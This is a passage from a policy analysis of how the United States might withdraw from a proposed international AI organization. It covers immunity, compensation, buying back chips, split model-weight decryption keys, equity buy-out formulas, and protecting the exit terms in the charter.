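A president acting alone would have much less authority, and the steel seizure case would be an obstacle. The President could withdraw the organization's immunities under the International Organizations Immunities Act, though these might lapse anyway once the United States left. Galbraith raises the same question about the International Cotton Advisory Committee, which is based in Washington and is one of the 66 organizations. Losing immunity would expose the organization to creditors and courts, but it would not give the government ownership of its chips.

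It is uncertain whether the government would owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The property of an organization owned entirely by governments might not count as private under the Justice Department's reasoning about Iranian assets. That argument is weaker if private companies have bought any of the 23% of equity open to them.

The other founders would be entitled to compensation under international law. They could also withhold whatever the organization owed the United States for its equity, and they would still have the data centers abroad.

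### Leaving the example charter after three years

The following example assumes that the United States leaves lawfully and that:

- Members have paid in $200 billion, of which the United States paid $104 billion, or 52%.
- The organization spent all of it on chips, half of them in the United States and half abroad.
- The price of computing power has fallen by 40% a year, so each half is now worth $21.6 billion.
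- The United States also gave the organization a copy of an American model and kept the original.
- The organization has trained a better model, which it owns.

If the charter includes a purchase option, the United States can buy back the chips on US soil for $21.6 billion. It would pay nothing for any chips it had only lent. Without an option or a loan, it would have to negotiate for the chips or seize them.

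The organization would keep the chips held abroad, and the host countries would have no reason to let them go. The United States would be paid for its interest in those chips through its equity.

If the United States left with its part of the split weights, the other eight founders could still decrypt the organization's models, since any six founders are enough. The United States would still have its original model, but it could not be sure that the organization had deleted its copy, even if the license had ended. If the United States had negotiated a veto over decryption, leaving with its part could lock the other founders out of their own models. To prevent this, the other founders should insist that a neutral party receive the American part as soon as the President gives notice of withdrawal.

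**The new model** belongs to the organization, and the United States would have no right to a copy unless the charter granted one. But the data centers in the United States have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the government might be able to take a copy anyway. To prevent this, the organization could move the model abroad on the day it received notice of withdrawal, but it would lose half its computing power. As a compromise, it could license the leaving member to use models finished before the notice, for civilian purposes only. The other founders would probably refuse if the newest model was close to AGI.

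The organization can only pay money for the **52% equity**, and the amount depends almost entirely on the formula. Suppose a buyer would pay $500 billion for the whole organization because of the new model, but the organization's accounts value only the chips.

| Buy-out formula | Value of the US share | After the US buys the chips on its soil |
|---|---|---|
| Amount paid in | $104.0 billion | $82.4 billion |
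| Value in the accounts | $22.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Market value | $260.0 billion | $238.4 billion |

The organization could not easily pay $238 billion, or even $82 billion, without selling chips it still needed. It could pay in installments, as the European Investment Bank is doing with Britain. Or the United States could keep its shares but give up its votes, leaving it in the same position as the companies that buy equity under the draft. It would then still receive 52% of the organization's profits after leaving, which the remaining members might resent more than a large one-time payment.

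If the United States left in order to train its own models, it could also find it much harder to get new chips for them. Under Forethought's draft, a country that trains a very large model without permission loses its good standing, and countries not in good standing are cut off from all AI-related trade. The remaining founders would include the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

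The other founders have a reason to settle all these terms before the charter takes effect. On one reading of the draft's voting rules, the United States could amend the treaty alone. It could then grant itself a right to leave, a copy of the newest model and a buy-out at market value, and give notice of withdrawal immediately. The charter should require every founder's consent to any change in the exit terms.
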